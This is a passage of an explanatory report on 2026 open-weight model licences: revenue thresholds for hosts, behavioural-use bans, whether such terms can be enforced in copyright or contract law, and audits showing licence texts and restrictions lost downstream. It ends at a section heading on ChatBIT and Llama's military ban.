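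The terms vary a lot in whom they affect. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, released M2.7 in April under a licence that forbids all commercial use without written permission. Two months later it released M3, which businesses may use freely in any product that earns up to $20 million a year, as long as they display a label and notify MiniMax once. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has a higher threshold, $50 million, but its licence restricts not only hosts but also "AI Work Assistants", which are mainly coding and office tools. The licence gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples and exempts translation and shopping apps. Huxiu thinks Alibaba doesn't mind other companies building on its best model unless they compete with its own products, and that seems right.

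Meta, which released Muse Spark Open in October, requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to the model. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports a threshold of $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing.

| Model | Who needs separate permission | What counts towards the threshold |
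|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Any company above 700 million monthly users | Users of all the group's products, in the month before release |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Every commercial user | No threshold |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users above $20 million a year | Revenue of the product that uses the model |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models, above $20 million in any 12 months | All the group's revenue |
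| Qwen3.8-Max | Companies that sell access to models or make AI work assistants, above $50 million a year | All the group's revenue |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The same kinds of company | No threshold |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that sell access to the model, above $20 million in 12 months | The company's gross revenue |

The last column can matter more than the size of the threshold. Suppose a supermarket chain with billions in revenue adds a recipe assistant that earns $1 million a year. If the assistant runs on M3, the chain must add a label and notify MiniMax, because only the assistant's revenue counts. If it runs on Kimi K3, the chain has no obligations unless another part of the group sells access to language models, in which case the chain needs an agreement before it can launch the assistant.

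### The Kimi K3 licence for three users

Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Its licence, published on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, starts much like the MIT licence, granting permission free of charge to "deal in the Software without restriction", where "Software" includes the weights. Numbered sections then add conditions. Section 1 requires copies to carry the copyright and permission notice, and requires users to obey the law. Section 2 restricts companies that sell access to models. Section 3 requires very successful products to display the name "Kimi K3". Section 4 exempts internal use from Sections 2 and 3, and Section 5 disclaims all warranties and liability.

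A cloud company with $10 billion in yearly revenue that has just started to sell access to language models would have to sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Selling this access is what Section 2 calls "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The company's revenue is also far above the threshold of $20 million in any 12 months.

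Selling access to any language model, not only K3, is enough to trigger this condition. The company would then need an agreement for every commercial use of K3, including putting it into its own photo app, even if it never planned to offer K3 to its cloud customers. If the app had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than $20 million a month, Section 3 would also require the label.

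The cloud company may still let its staff use K3 internally without an agreement. The licence defines internal use as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. Summaries of staff meetings clearly qualify. Code written with K3 for a product the company sells may not, because some of the model's output then arguably reaches third parties. The company can avoid this uncertainty by using K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner, which Section 4 also exempts.

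A start-up that runs K3 on rented machines and sells a legal research tool to law firms has much more freedom. Section 2 does not cover products that embed the model in specific features, so the start-up needs no agreement, however much it earns. It needs the label only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

If the start-up instead sells direct access to K3 so that customers can build their own tools on it, it needs an agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Huxiu notes that a start-up earning $19 million, all from selling access to models, would owe nothing. SiliconFlow, the largest independent Chinese company in this business, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. But the revenue of affiliates also counts towards the threshold, and the licence does not define "affiliates". If a large company bought the start-up, it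 could cross the threshold immediately, even if its own revenue had not grown.

A person who runs K3 at home for their own purposes has almost no obligations under its licence. Section 1 requires them to keep the notice with any copies and obey the law, and under Section 5 they cannot expect compensation if the model causes damage. Sections 2 and 3 do not apply to someone who has neither a hosting business nor a very successful product, and Section 4 would exempt private use in any case. The user may fine-tune K3 until it refuses nothing. They may also publish the changed version, which would no longer be internal use but would still not bring them under Sections 2 and 3. Hardware is much more likely than the licence to limit a private user, because the weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

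Even Section 1 is slightly more restrictive than free-software standards allow. The Open Source Initiative does not let a licence make compliance with export controls a condition, but Moonshot makes compliance with all applicable law a condition. In a country that bans criticism of the government, a dissident who used K3 to draft a leaflet criticising it would break the licence as well as the law.

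The duty to obey the law is also the licence's only term on misuse. Its terms are strictest for a large cloud company, which can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, and loosest for an anonymous person at home. That makes sense if the aim is to collect revenue from hosts, but it does nothing to stop dangerous private use that the law doesn't already forbid.

### Excluded countries

The licence for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Huxiu reports that MiniMax's head of developer relations attributed the American exclusion to a lawsuit from Hollywood studios over generated video. For the other places, MiniMax cited regulation that is still changing. Organisations there can apply for permission if they promise suitable compliance measures.

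In its acceptable use policy for Llama 4, Meta withholds the licence for *multimodal* models, which handle images or other media as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. The exclusion does not apply to people who only use a finished product. A French start-up therefore may not fine-tune such a model, but an American competitor may build an app on it and sell the app in France.

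Territorial limits seem designed to reduce the developer's legal exposure, and they do not keep harm out of the excluded countries. A deepfake made with H3 in Brazil can reach viewers in Seoul as easily as one made in Seoul.

The next table compares the main terms of six licences. It leaves out the thresholds, given above, and Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans.

| Licence | Purposes | Fine-tuning | Sharing copies | Hosting |
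|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Any | Yes | Yes, with notices | Yes |
| OpenRAIL-M | Any not on its list | Yes | Yes, if the bans go with the copy | Yes, if users must comply |
| Gemma before version 4 | Any lawful purpose not on Google's list | Yes | Yes, with the bans and Google's terms | Yes, if customers accept the bans |
| Llama 4 | Any lawful purpose not on Meta's list | Yes, but perhaps not to remove safety measures | Yes, with the licence and a "Built with Llama" label | Yes, with the same label |
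| Kimi K3 | Any lawful purpose | Yes | Yes, with the notice | Yes, but large companies need an agreement |
| Muse Spark Open | Not military or critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes, inside other products, with a label | Yes, but large companies need an agreement |

### What changed in 2026

On 2 April 2026 Google dropped its behavioural restrictions for new Gemma models. Its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), says people had downloaded earlier versions over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. It lists autonomy, control and clarity as the benefits of Apache 2.0, and says developers will no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Google's argument is about convenience for developers, and it does not claim that misuse had become less worrying or that the bans had failed to prevent it.

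The older Gemma models keep their restrictions, but these now have little effect because anyone can instead download Gemma 4, which Google describes as its most capable open model family, and use it for any purpose.

Other developers were adding commercial restrictions in the same months. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what it called a modified MIT licence, whose only addition was the labelling requirement for very successful products. A year later, K3's licence added the condition for hosts. Willison notes that Moonshot stopped calling the licence modified MIT and, to its credit, describes K3 as "open weight" rather than open source.

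Alibaba loosened its Qwen licences and then tightened some of them. The licence for its first Qwen model, in 2023, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission. Alibaba later moved many models to Apache 2.0 to attract developers, and then restricted Qwen3.8-Max. On 26 August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview of its next generation. Any company, whatever its revenue, needs permission to use Flash-Next commercially if it sells access to models or makes AI work assistants.

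MiniMax changed its licence in the other direction between M2.7 and M3, apparently in response to complaints. Huxiu quotes a user who thanked the company for listening, though some developers still found MiniMax's definition of commercial use vague.

Several companies now restrict their best model and leave a smaller one under a permissive licence. Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, which is much smaller than Max. Meta did the same for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its "clean" licence as an improvement on the Llama terms. Two months later Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open under a new licence with restrictions.

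Muse Spark Open, Meta's strongest open-weight model, has both kinds of restriction. Besides the threshold for hosts, Riley reports a ban on military and critical infrastructure uses, two of the lawful purposes that Llama 4's policy also forbids. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only the "limited commercial terms". Its section on safety describes extra safety training and tests against Meta's own thresholds for release but does not refer to the licence, so Meta did not publicly present the ban as a reason to think the release safe.

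DeepSeek and Zhipu found other ways to make money. On 13 August DeepSeek published a new version of V4-Pro under the MIT licence and announced that the peak price of its own hosted service would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. The licence lets any competitor with enough hardware offer the model for less. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that third parties could not match the company's costs, but the price rise makes that claim less plausible. Zhipu has steadily loosened its terms. It limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research, then allowed commercial use for companies that registered, and has used MIT for its flagship open models since GLM-4.5.

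There was no general move towards or away from libre licences in 2026. Google dropped its bans on particular purposes, while the new restrictions from Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax mostly concern who earns money from a model. Those restrictions do little to stop misuse, since a small criminal group falls below any revenue threshold.

### The dispute over behavioural restrictions

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues argued for licences that restrict how AI is used. They said that ethical guidelines can shape norms but are hard to enforce, and that a licence could turn some of them into legal conditions. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.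 They worried that too many different versions would confuse users, and proposed standard clauses that developers could adapt for fields such as medicine.

Mitchell also argues that a believable threat of legal action can deter people even if nobody ever sues. It works on people who are identifiable and accountable, and who read the terms and know they could be sued. Under the MIT licence, by contrast, would-be abusers know that the developer has given them permission. How far courts would uphold restrictive terms is uncertain, but a company's lawyers may advise against a project just to avoid finding out.

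The Free Software Foundation rejected RAILs in an April 2026 post by its licensing and compliance manager, which Slashdot quotes at length. The foundation's claim that the licences are nonfree follows directly from freedom 0, but its claim that they are also unethical needs more argument.

One of its complaints is that RAILs do not require developers to publish the training materials and source code it asks for. Defenders can answer that MIT and Apache 2.0 do not require this either. The complaint is a good reason to publish more, but a developer could publish everything and still ban crime prediction, one of the uses RAILs commonly forbid.

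The foundation also argues that a licence can restrict use and still be an instrument of power over users. Meta's policy is a fair example, since Meta decides which prohibited uses to allow. A defender of such restrictions would probably reply that other people need protection too. If a landlord screens tenants with a model that rejects people because of their ethnicity, the landlord has all the freedoms of a user, while the tenants have none because they never received the software. A restriction such as Meta's ban on discrimination in housing is meant to protect people like them. Much of the dispute is about whether a software licence should protect only the people who run the software or also the people they use it on.

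The foundation's strongest point seems to be that denying people a program also prevents them from using it for the common good. This is a serious problem for broad bans. Llama 4's restriction on critical infrastructure, for example, could stop a water company from using the model to find leaks. The problem is much smaller for a ban on designing biological weapons, which would barely affect legitimate users as long as its wording did not deter vaccine researchers.

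The foundation would rather see governments and communities support freedom-respecting tools, and developers use strong copyleft licences backed by organisations that can afford to enforce them. A defender of use restrictions can also favour public support, but not copyleft, which prevents people from adding such restrictions. The GPL also wouldn't do much about a police force that runs a surveillance model on its own computers, because the licence's main duties begin when someone passes a program on.

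One Slashdot reader objected that copyleft licences are also lists of restrictions, and that the foundation just prefers its own. The foundation can reasonably reply that copyleft sets conditions on distributing software but none on what people use it for. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that developers are wrong to care what their work is used for.

Mitchell suspects that some developers choose OpenRAIL-M mostly to feel less responsible for what others do with their work. He outlines a stronger licence for developers who want to prevent misuse. It would clearly bind users, make downstream developers enforce the bans and report suspected violations, and let victims of misuse sue. It would probably deter more people, but it would also strengthen the foundation's objection, because each of these changes gives someone else more power over what users do.

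## Whether licence restrictions on weights can be enforced in law

The two main legal grounds for enforcing a model licence are copyright and contract. Copyright lets the author of a work decide who may copy, change and distribute it. Anyone who does these things without the author's permission infringes the copyright, even if they have never seen the licence. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

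If copyright protects weights, a developer can sue anyone who copies them outside the licence terms, even someone who never accepted the licence. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the user accepted it.

### Copyright in weights

American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said that a person must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" the elements that make it a work of authorship. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply this test to weights and conclude that most would probably fail it. People choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a customer who gives instructions to an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the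 comparison fits developers equally well.

A second obstacle to protecting weights is that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation. The numbers serve to turn inputs into outputs, and they express very little.

American courts protect object code by copyright even though people cannot read it either, which suggests that weights could be protected too. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, while weights do not translate any human text. This poses a problem for the Open Source Initiative, which also says that nobody programs a model. If nobody does, it is hard to say who the author is, and without an author there is no copyright to support the model's licence.

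Developers could also argue that the weights are a compilation of the training data, since US law protects a creative selection of material. But scraping most of the internet and filtering it automatically involves little creative selection, and a model rarely resembles its dataset closely enough to count as a version of it. Or a developer could write a text, train the model to memorise it, and claim that the weights contain a copy of it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would make this claim in court, because authors who are suing AI companies make the same argument about their books. Copyright probably protects the code that runs a model, but users can usually run the weights with other software.

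*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains a copy of a book in the legal sense, downloading the weights makes a new copy and may itself infringe. Some authors whose work was used in training may therefore have a claim over the weights, even if the developer has no copyright in them. The developer's licence, even the MIT licence, would not protect users from such a claim, because the developer cannot give permission on an author's behalf.

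Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide written by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that no American court had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026, and describes such copyright as unlikely. British law is more favourable to developers because it treats a computer-generated work as having an author. A developer could try to argue that weights qualify as such a work. AIMultiple reports that the government proposed in March 2026 to abolish this rule, but it remains in force unless Parliament changes the law.

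### Database rights, trade secrets and unfair competition

The European Union gives people who invest heavily in a database a separate right that does not require creativity. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that this right could cover weights. A database has to be a collection of independent, individually accessible items. A program can look up any single weight, but the number means nothing by itself. The post answers that the EU's highest court has accepted a topographical map as a database, and that the items only need to have value for someone interested in them.

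The investment requirement is a bigger problem, because only money spent on finding, checking or presenting existing material counts, not money spent on creating it. The post suggests that training collects and organises information that was already in the data, which seems a stretch. A weight's value, such as 0.1, existed as a number before training, but developers don't spend millions of dollars to find existing numbers.

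If the argument succeeded, it would help some developers a great deal. The right lasts 15 years, applies even to people who have no contract with the developer, and would cover a fine-tuned model that still contained a substantial part of the original weights. But only companies and people based in the EU can hold it, so the French developer Mistral might benefit, while Meta and Moonshot would not.

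Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a developer's own servers can qualify. Once the developer lets everyone download them, they are no longer secret, though unpublished training data or filtering code may still qualify.

In China, unfair competition law is another possible basis for protecting a model. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that turned users' photos and videos into animated characters, and a rival app called B612 then launched a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in some of their parameters. On 31 March 2025 it ruled that unfair competition law protected Douyin's model but copyright law did not (National Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with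 the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*, 2025). The court relied on Douyin's investment and the commercial advantage it had gained.

Douyin had given its rival no permission, whereas Moonshot lets everyone download Kimi K3. Moonshot could still use similar reasoning against a large host that ignored the K3 licence. The ruling would probably be much less useful against someone who used K3 for fraud, because a fraudster does not compete with Moonshot.

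### Conditions and promises

Even if a court found that copyright protects a model's weights, breaking the licence would not always infringe that copyright. Lawyers distinguish a *condition*, which limits the permission to copy, from a *covenant*, which is a promise the user makes in return for that permission. A user who breaks a condition is copying without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement. If the user breaks only a covenant, the permission still stands and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

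The leading American case concerns DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips in model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed the group that published it, and anyone could download it at no charge under an open-source licence called the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included parts of DecoderPro's files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of what it had changed. Jacobsen asked for an injunction, a court order to stop. The trial court refused because it read the licence as so broad that Katzer had at most broken a contract.

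In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial court. The Artistic License let people copy and change the program "provided that" they marked their changes and met one of several further requirements. Under California law these words usually create a condition, so Katzer could be liable for copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the injunction. It also rejected Katzer's argument that Jacobsen had no economic rights to protect because he gave the program away, since a developer who charges nothing can still gain users, a reputation and free improvements from strangers.

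The classification mattered because courts in that part of the country then presumed that copyright infringement, but not breach of contract, caused irreparable harm, which made an injunction much easier to get. According to Chambers, American courts no longer presume irreparable harm in copyright cases either, but copyright still offers better remedies. An owner who registered the work in time can ask for up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving a loss. In a contract case the developer normally has to prove its financial loss, which would be hard if it gave the model away and someone used it to spy on dissidents.

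Jacobsen's conditions concerned copying and distribution, which copyright controls, but behavioural restrictions fit copyright less well. Henderson and Lemley cite a later case, *MDY v. Blizzard*, in which the court said that a breach counts as infringement only if it is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights. A duty to include the licence with every copy clearly has that connection, but a ban on writing fraudulent emails may not, because it concerns what the user does with the output. The developer could answer that running a model copies the weights into the computer's memory, and that it had allowed this copying only for other purposes. If a court rejected that answer, a developer would have better remedies against someone who deleted an MIT notice than against someone who used the model for fraud.

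### Who agreed to the terms

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer needs a contract. American courts usually enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, but usually not terms that a website merely posts. Pages that display a notice near a sign-in button fall in between. Meta requires people to click to accept its terms before they can download Llama from its official repository, so those users have probably made a contract. But people often re-upload models to pages that don't require agreement, sometimes with the licence changed or missing.

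*Licences for local AI models* (2025), by the Austrian law firm Schoenherr, points out that under Austrian law someone has to prove that a contract exists, and the user has little reason to help. With ordinary software, a user who denies having accepted the licence has no other permission to copy the program. If nobody has rights in the weights, the user needs no permission and can simply deny having agreed to the licence.

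A contract also normally binds only the people who agree to it. If a user clicks "I agree" and then gives the weights to a friend, the friend has promised the developer nothing. Courts have sometimes allowed terms attached to an object or a piece of software to bind whoever receives it, but Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work for AI models, because there is probably no property for the terms to attach to.

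Contractual restrictions have the same weakness when applied to derived models. Copyright automatically gives an author rights over adaptations as well as exact copies, but a developer relying on contract needs each person who fine-tunes and republishes a model to obtain a new agreement from each recipient.

### When federal law overrides the contract

Even a user who did click may have a defence. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal law can *pre-empt*, or override, state law that conflicts with it. The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley note that it can do so even where copyright does not protect the material. Congress left facts and ideas free for the public to use, and a company could defeat that purpose if posting terms on a website gave it the same control as copyright.

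Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeal court in Chicago held that rights under a simple contract are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract requires an agreement and copyright does not. Under this reasoning, which many other courts have followed, copyright law overrides almost no contracts.

The federal appeal court in New York took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, said that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the songs, so it could not sue for infringement. The court rejected its contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which the Copyright Act governs. A developer with no copyright in its weights would be in much the same position if it sued someone for copying them.

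In 2024 William Alsup, a trial judge in California, went further in a case the social network X brought against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts and sold the data. He ruled, without relying on the express rule, that the Copyright Act overrode X's claims about this collection and sale, because X was using standard terms to build a "private copyright system" over material it did not own. He distinguished these terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies.

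Henderson and Lemley expect bans on using a model to build a competitor to be the most vulnerable licence terms, because they do little besides restrict copying and competition. Limits on commercial use might do better, because courts often uphold promises to pay, and a ban on free commercial use can be seen as a requirement to pay for it. The 2026 restrictions on hosts look like these commercial limits if a host can buy permission at a reasonable price, but more like a ban on competition if the developer simply refuses to deal with its rivals.

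Behavioural restrictions have the best chance of being enforced. A ban on impersonating people concerns the user's purpose, so a court can base its decision on more than copying. Henderson and Lemley think such bans should survive unless they disguise a commercial restriction, but warn that these terms too would face a serious challenge if other courts adopted Alsup's reasoning.

Two federal statutes probably do not help developers enforce licence restrictions on weights. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer might describe its model's trained refusals as such a lock. But the Copyright Office has said that bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, does not violate that rule. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch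 to apply it to someone who removes refusals from a downloaded model, because the developer has already given that person access to the whole model.

Some regard licences on open weights as even harder to enforce than the terms of an online service, whose operator can close an account without going to court. Meta's licence also allows people to share the weights, so the number of holders who never dealt with Meta keeps growing.

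### How strong the argument is

The pre-emption argument depends heavily on where the developer sues. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may be enforceable against people who agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. Alsup's ruling is also only one trial judge's view.

The Copyright Act overrides state-law claims only if they concern the kinds of material that copyright deals with. If weights are unprotected because they are a method rather than a kind of writing, a developer can argue that they fall outside the Act and that its contract therefore survives. A federal appeal court in Atlanta reasoned this way about ideas in 2004. Henderson and Lemley call that decision an outlier at odds with the statute, but no court has directly decided whether a text produced by a machine falls within the Act's scope.

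Developers are in their best position against large companies. If Moonshot negotiates a signed agreement with a cloud company, it can easily prove who agreed, and the contract is the kind that Alsup set apart. Terms that may not be enforceable also deter companies more than anonymous users, as Mitchell argued. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, advises businesses to examine the licence before other legal issues and to check the licensing history of any weights that someone else has modified.

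Henderson and Lemley warn that terms a court might never enforce can still discourage researchers from testing whether a model's refusals can be removed, without stopping people who plan to misuse it. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose making some terms void and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Penalties would make developers more careful about what they forbid, but could also lead them to drop a reasonable ban just because no court had tested it.

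No court has settled these questions for open weights. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer who had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no decided or pending suit to enforce an open-weight licence. Meta came closest in 2023, when it sent notices claiming copyright infringement to have unofficial copies of the first Llama model removed from the internet. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

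Developers have good reasons not to sue. Many trained their models on websites whose terms forbid scraping, and they would not want to help establish that such terms are binding. A developer that sued and lost would also show publicly that its licence could not be enforced.

### One ban, four parties

Suppose an American developer requires people to click to accept a licence before downloading its model. The licence bans impersonating real people without their consent, and requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same ban on recipients. A game studio accepts, fine-tunes the model to speak like fictional characters, and publishes its version with the licence in a text file that nobody has to accept. A hobbyist downloads the studio's version and re-uploads it, labelled as MIT-licensed. An anonymous user then uses that copy to impersonate a company director and trick an accountant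 into sending money.

The table shows what the developer could claim against each of the other three.

| Defendant | Under contract | Under copyright, if it protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Studio | Breach, on the ground that an unaccepted text file does not impose the ban | Infringement, if passing on the ban was a condition of the licence |
| Hobbyist | Probably nothing, since the hobbyist accepted no terms | Infringement, for distributing copies without the ban |
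| Anonymous user | Nothing | Infringement, for copying without valid permission |

The claim against the studio is the easiest to bring, even though the studio has done the least harm. The developer would struggle to prove that a missing click caused it any loss, but it could ask a court to order the studio to fix its download page.

If the studio had required the hobbyist to click to accept an agreement, it could have sued the hobbyist for breaking it. The developer probably could not have sued unless the licence gave it rights under that agreement. Mitchell found this gap in OpenRAIL-M.

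If copyright protects the weights, an MIT label added by a hobbyist is worthless, because only the developer can license them. An anonymous user who relied on the label could still infringe, and their ignorance would affect only the size of the damages. If copyright does not protect the weights, the label hardly matters, because the user needed no permission and never agreed to the developer's terms.

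The ban on impersonation has a fair chance of surviving pre-emption because it has little to do with copying. But the duty to pass the ban on governs the distribution of copies, which is much closer to what copyright controls, so a court might find it pre-empted. The developer could then enforce the ban against the first person who downloaded the model but could not make that person extend it to anyone else.

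The accountant's employer can sue the anonymous user for fraud, and the director may have a claim under state laws on the use of a person's name or likeness. Prosecutors can bring charges. None of this depends on the licence, but someone still has to find out who the user is.

### What happens to libre licences

Libre licences depend on the same copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) calls open-source licences copyright licences "at their core" and argues that the GPL and other copyleft licences face a particular problem.

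Suppose a developer releases weights under the GPL, and a company fine-tunes them and sells the result under a licence that forbids sharing. With ordinary software, the developer could sue for copyright infringement. If copyright does not protect the weights, the company does not need a licence to use them and can ignore the GPL's conditions. The Free Software Foundation recommends copyleft in place of behavioural restrictions, but for weights both rely on copyright protection that may not exist.

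Copyleft may even be harder to enforce than Meta's Llama licence. Meta can fall back on the contract people make when they click to download the model. The Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to depend on a click, so a developer who follows it would have to persuade a court that users agreed in some other way.

Permissive licences lose much less if copyright does not protect weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that 61.4% of 500 leading models use them. Users of these models would no longer have to keep the copyright notice, but they could still run, change and share the weights. Someone who obtained a restricted model without agreeing to any terms would have nearly the same freedom, as far as the developer's rights are concerned. An MIT label would still be useful to a cautious company, because a developer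 that has given everyone permission would have little basis to sue over the weights, even if a court later decides that copyright protects them.

Copyleft would still work for the training code and any other human-written software in the release. A company that distributed a modified version of a GPL training script would have to share its changes to the script, but it could keep the weights it produced with the script private.

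## Who keeps to the licence terms in practice

No developer appears to have gone to court over an open-weight licence, so people who follow one usually do so for reasons other than the threat of a lawsuit. Researchers have measured how often licence texts and labels are kept as models pass from one developer to the next. It is harder to measure whether people obey a term that forbids something they want to do, and the best evidence is a few public cases.

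### Missing licence texts

The largest collection of open-weight models is on the website Hugging Face. An uploader names a licence in the model's description, and the site displays it as a label. But the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD require anyone who passes on a copy to include the licence text and the copyright notice, which is hard to do if the original upload left them out.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked how often those files exist. They narrowed the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 to 6,664 that had traceable training data and appeared in working code on GitHub. Where the dataset, model and application all carried one of the three permissive labels, they used a scanner to look for the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

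| Labelled permissive | Number checked | Had the full licence text | Had the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models. Well-known organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of them, only seven had both the text and a notice. Applications probably do better because GitHub's users expect a licence file at the top of every project. Software authors also sometimes win in court, as in 2024, when a French appeal court ordered Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL.

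Jewitt and colleagues warn that if the licence text is missing, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving the user without permission. This seems too pessimistic for most models. A developer who labels its own model MIT but forgets to attach the text has not broken its own licence, and it would have trouble suing someone who relied on the label. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, mentions implied permission as one argument such a user might make. The risk is greater when the uploader does not own the model, because the label may be wrong.

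The audit also checked whether applications kept the notice when they used one of the few models that had both the licence text and a notice. Only 121 of the 2,104 links between these models and applications (5.75%) preserved it. Counting the rest as breaches would probably overstate the number, because the duty to include the notice applies to copies. The researchers found the applications by searching for code that loads a model by name. Such code usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the application's author may never give anyone a copy of the model.

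### Restrictions that disappear downstream

Dropping a licence's ban on weapons or surveillance matters more for safety than dropping an MIT notice. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched about 7,000 popular models to 136,375 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application replaced the model's restrictive terms with a permissive licence.

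A larger share disappears when the model has an AI-specific licence, such as OpenRAIL or the Llama licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. AI-specific labels survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and 77.9% of those steps ended in a permissive label. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with banned purposes, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped StarCoder's. (The 2025 audit found that only 0.4% of AI-specific labels survived this step. The two audits sampled and counted differently, so the higher figure is not good evidence that developers have become more careful.)

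Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers respond to terms they cannot satisfy by labelling their own work permissive or leaving the licence out. Many may have picked a licence for their own code without thinking about the model. That can be lawful, since an application's code may carry the MIT licence while the model inside it keeps its own terms, as long as the developer passes those terms on. The audit compared labels, so it cannot distinguish developers who ignored a ban from those who did not know about it.

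Fine-tuned models lose restrictions too. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and reconstructed family lines in which people had fine-tuned, compressed or merged one model to make the next. They judged 34.8% of the licence patterns in these lines incompatible. Roughly a fifth of the conflicts were moves from a licence with AI-specific restrictions to an ordinary one. More than half the models had no licence label, and when they filled the gaps with predicted labels, the incompatible share rose only to 36.8%. The lower figure is safer to use because nobody granted the predicted licences.

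*Don't Trust the Label* and the other audits above are not fully independent. They share two researchers, Bram Adams and Ahmed Hassan of Queen's University in Canada, and the three that trace applications use much the same method. However, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found the same drift from restrictive towards permissive licences. One of its examples is Gemma, even though Google requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on its terms.

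Many users would not learn about a ban even if they read the model's page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found a reference to an acceptable use policy for only 106 of the 500 most downloaded models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model pages do not mention it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits uses that the policy forbids.

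All of these audits check whether developers keep licence notices and pass on the terms, not how they use the models. A police force that used a model for surveillance its licence bans would pass if it kept every notice in place, while a student who dropped the licence from a harmless translation app would fail. The audits do show that a ban is unlikely to reach the final user if each developer has to pass it on to the next.

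### ChatBIT and the Llama military ban

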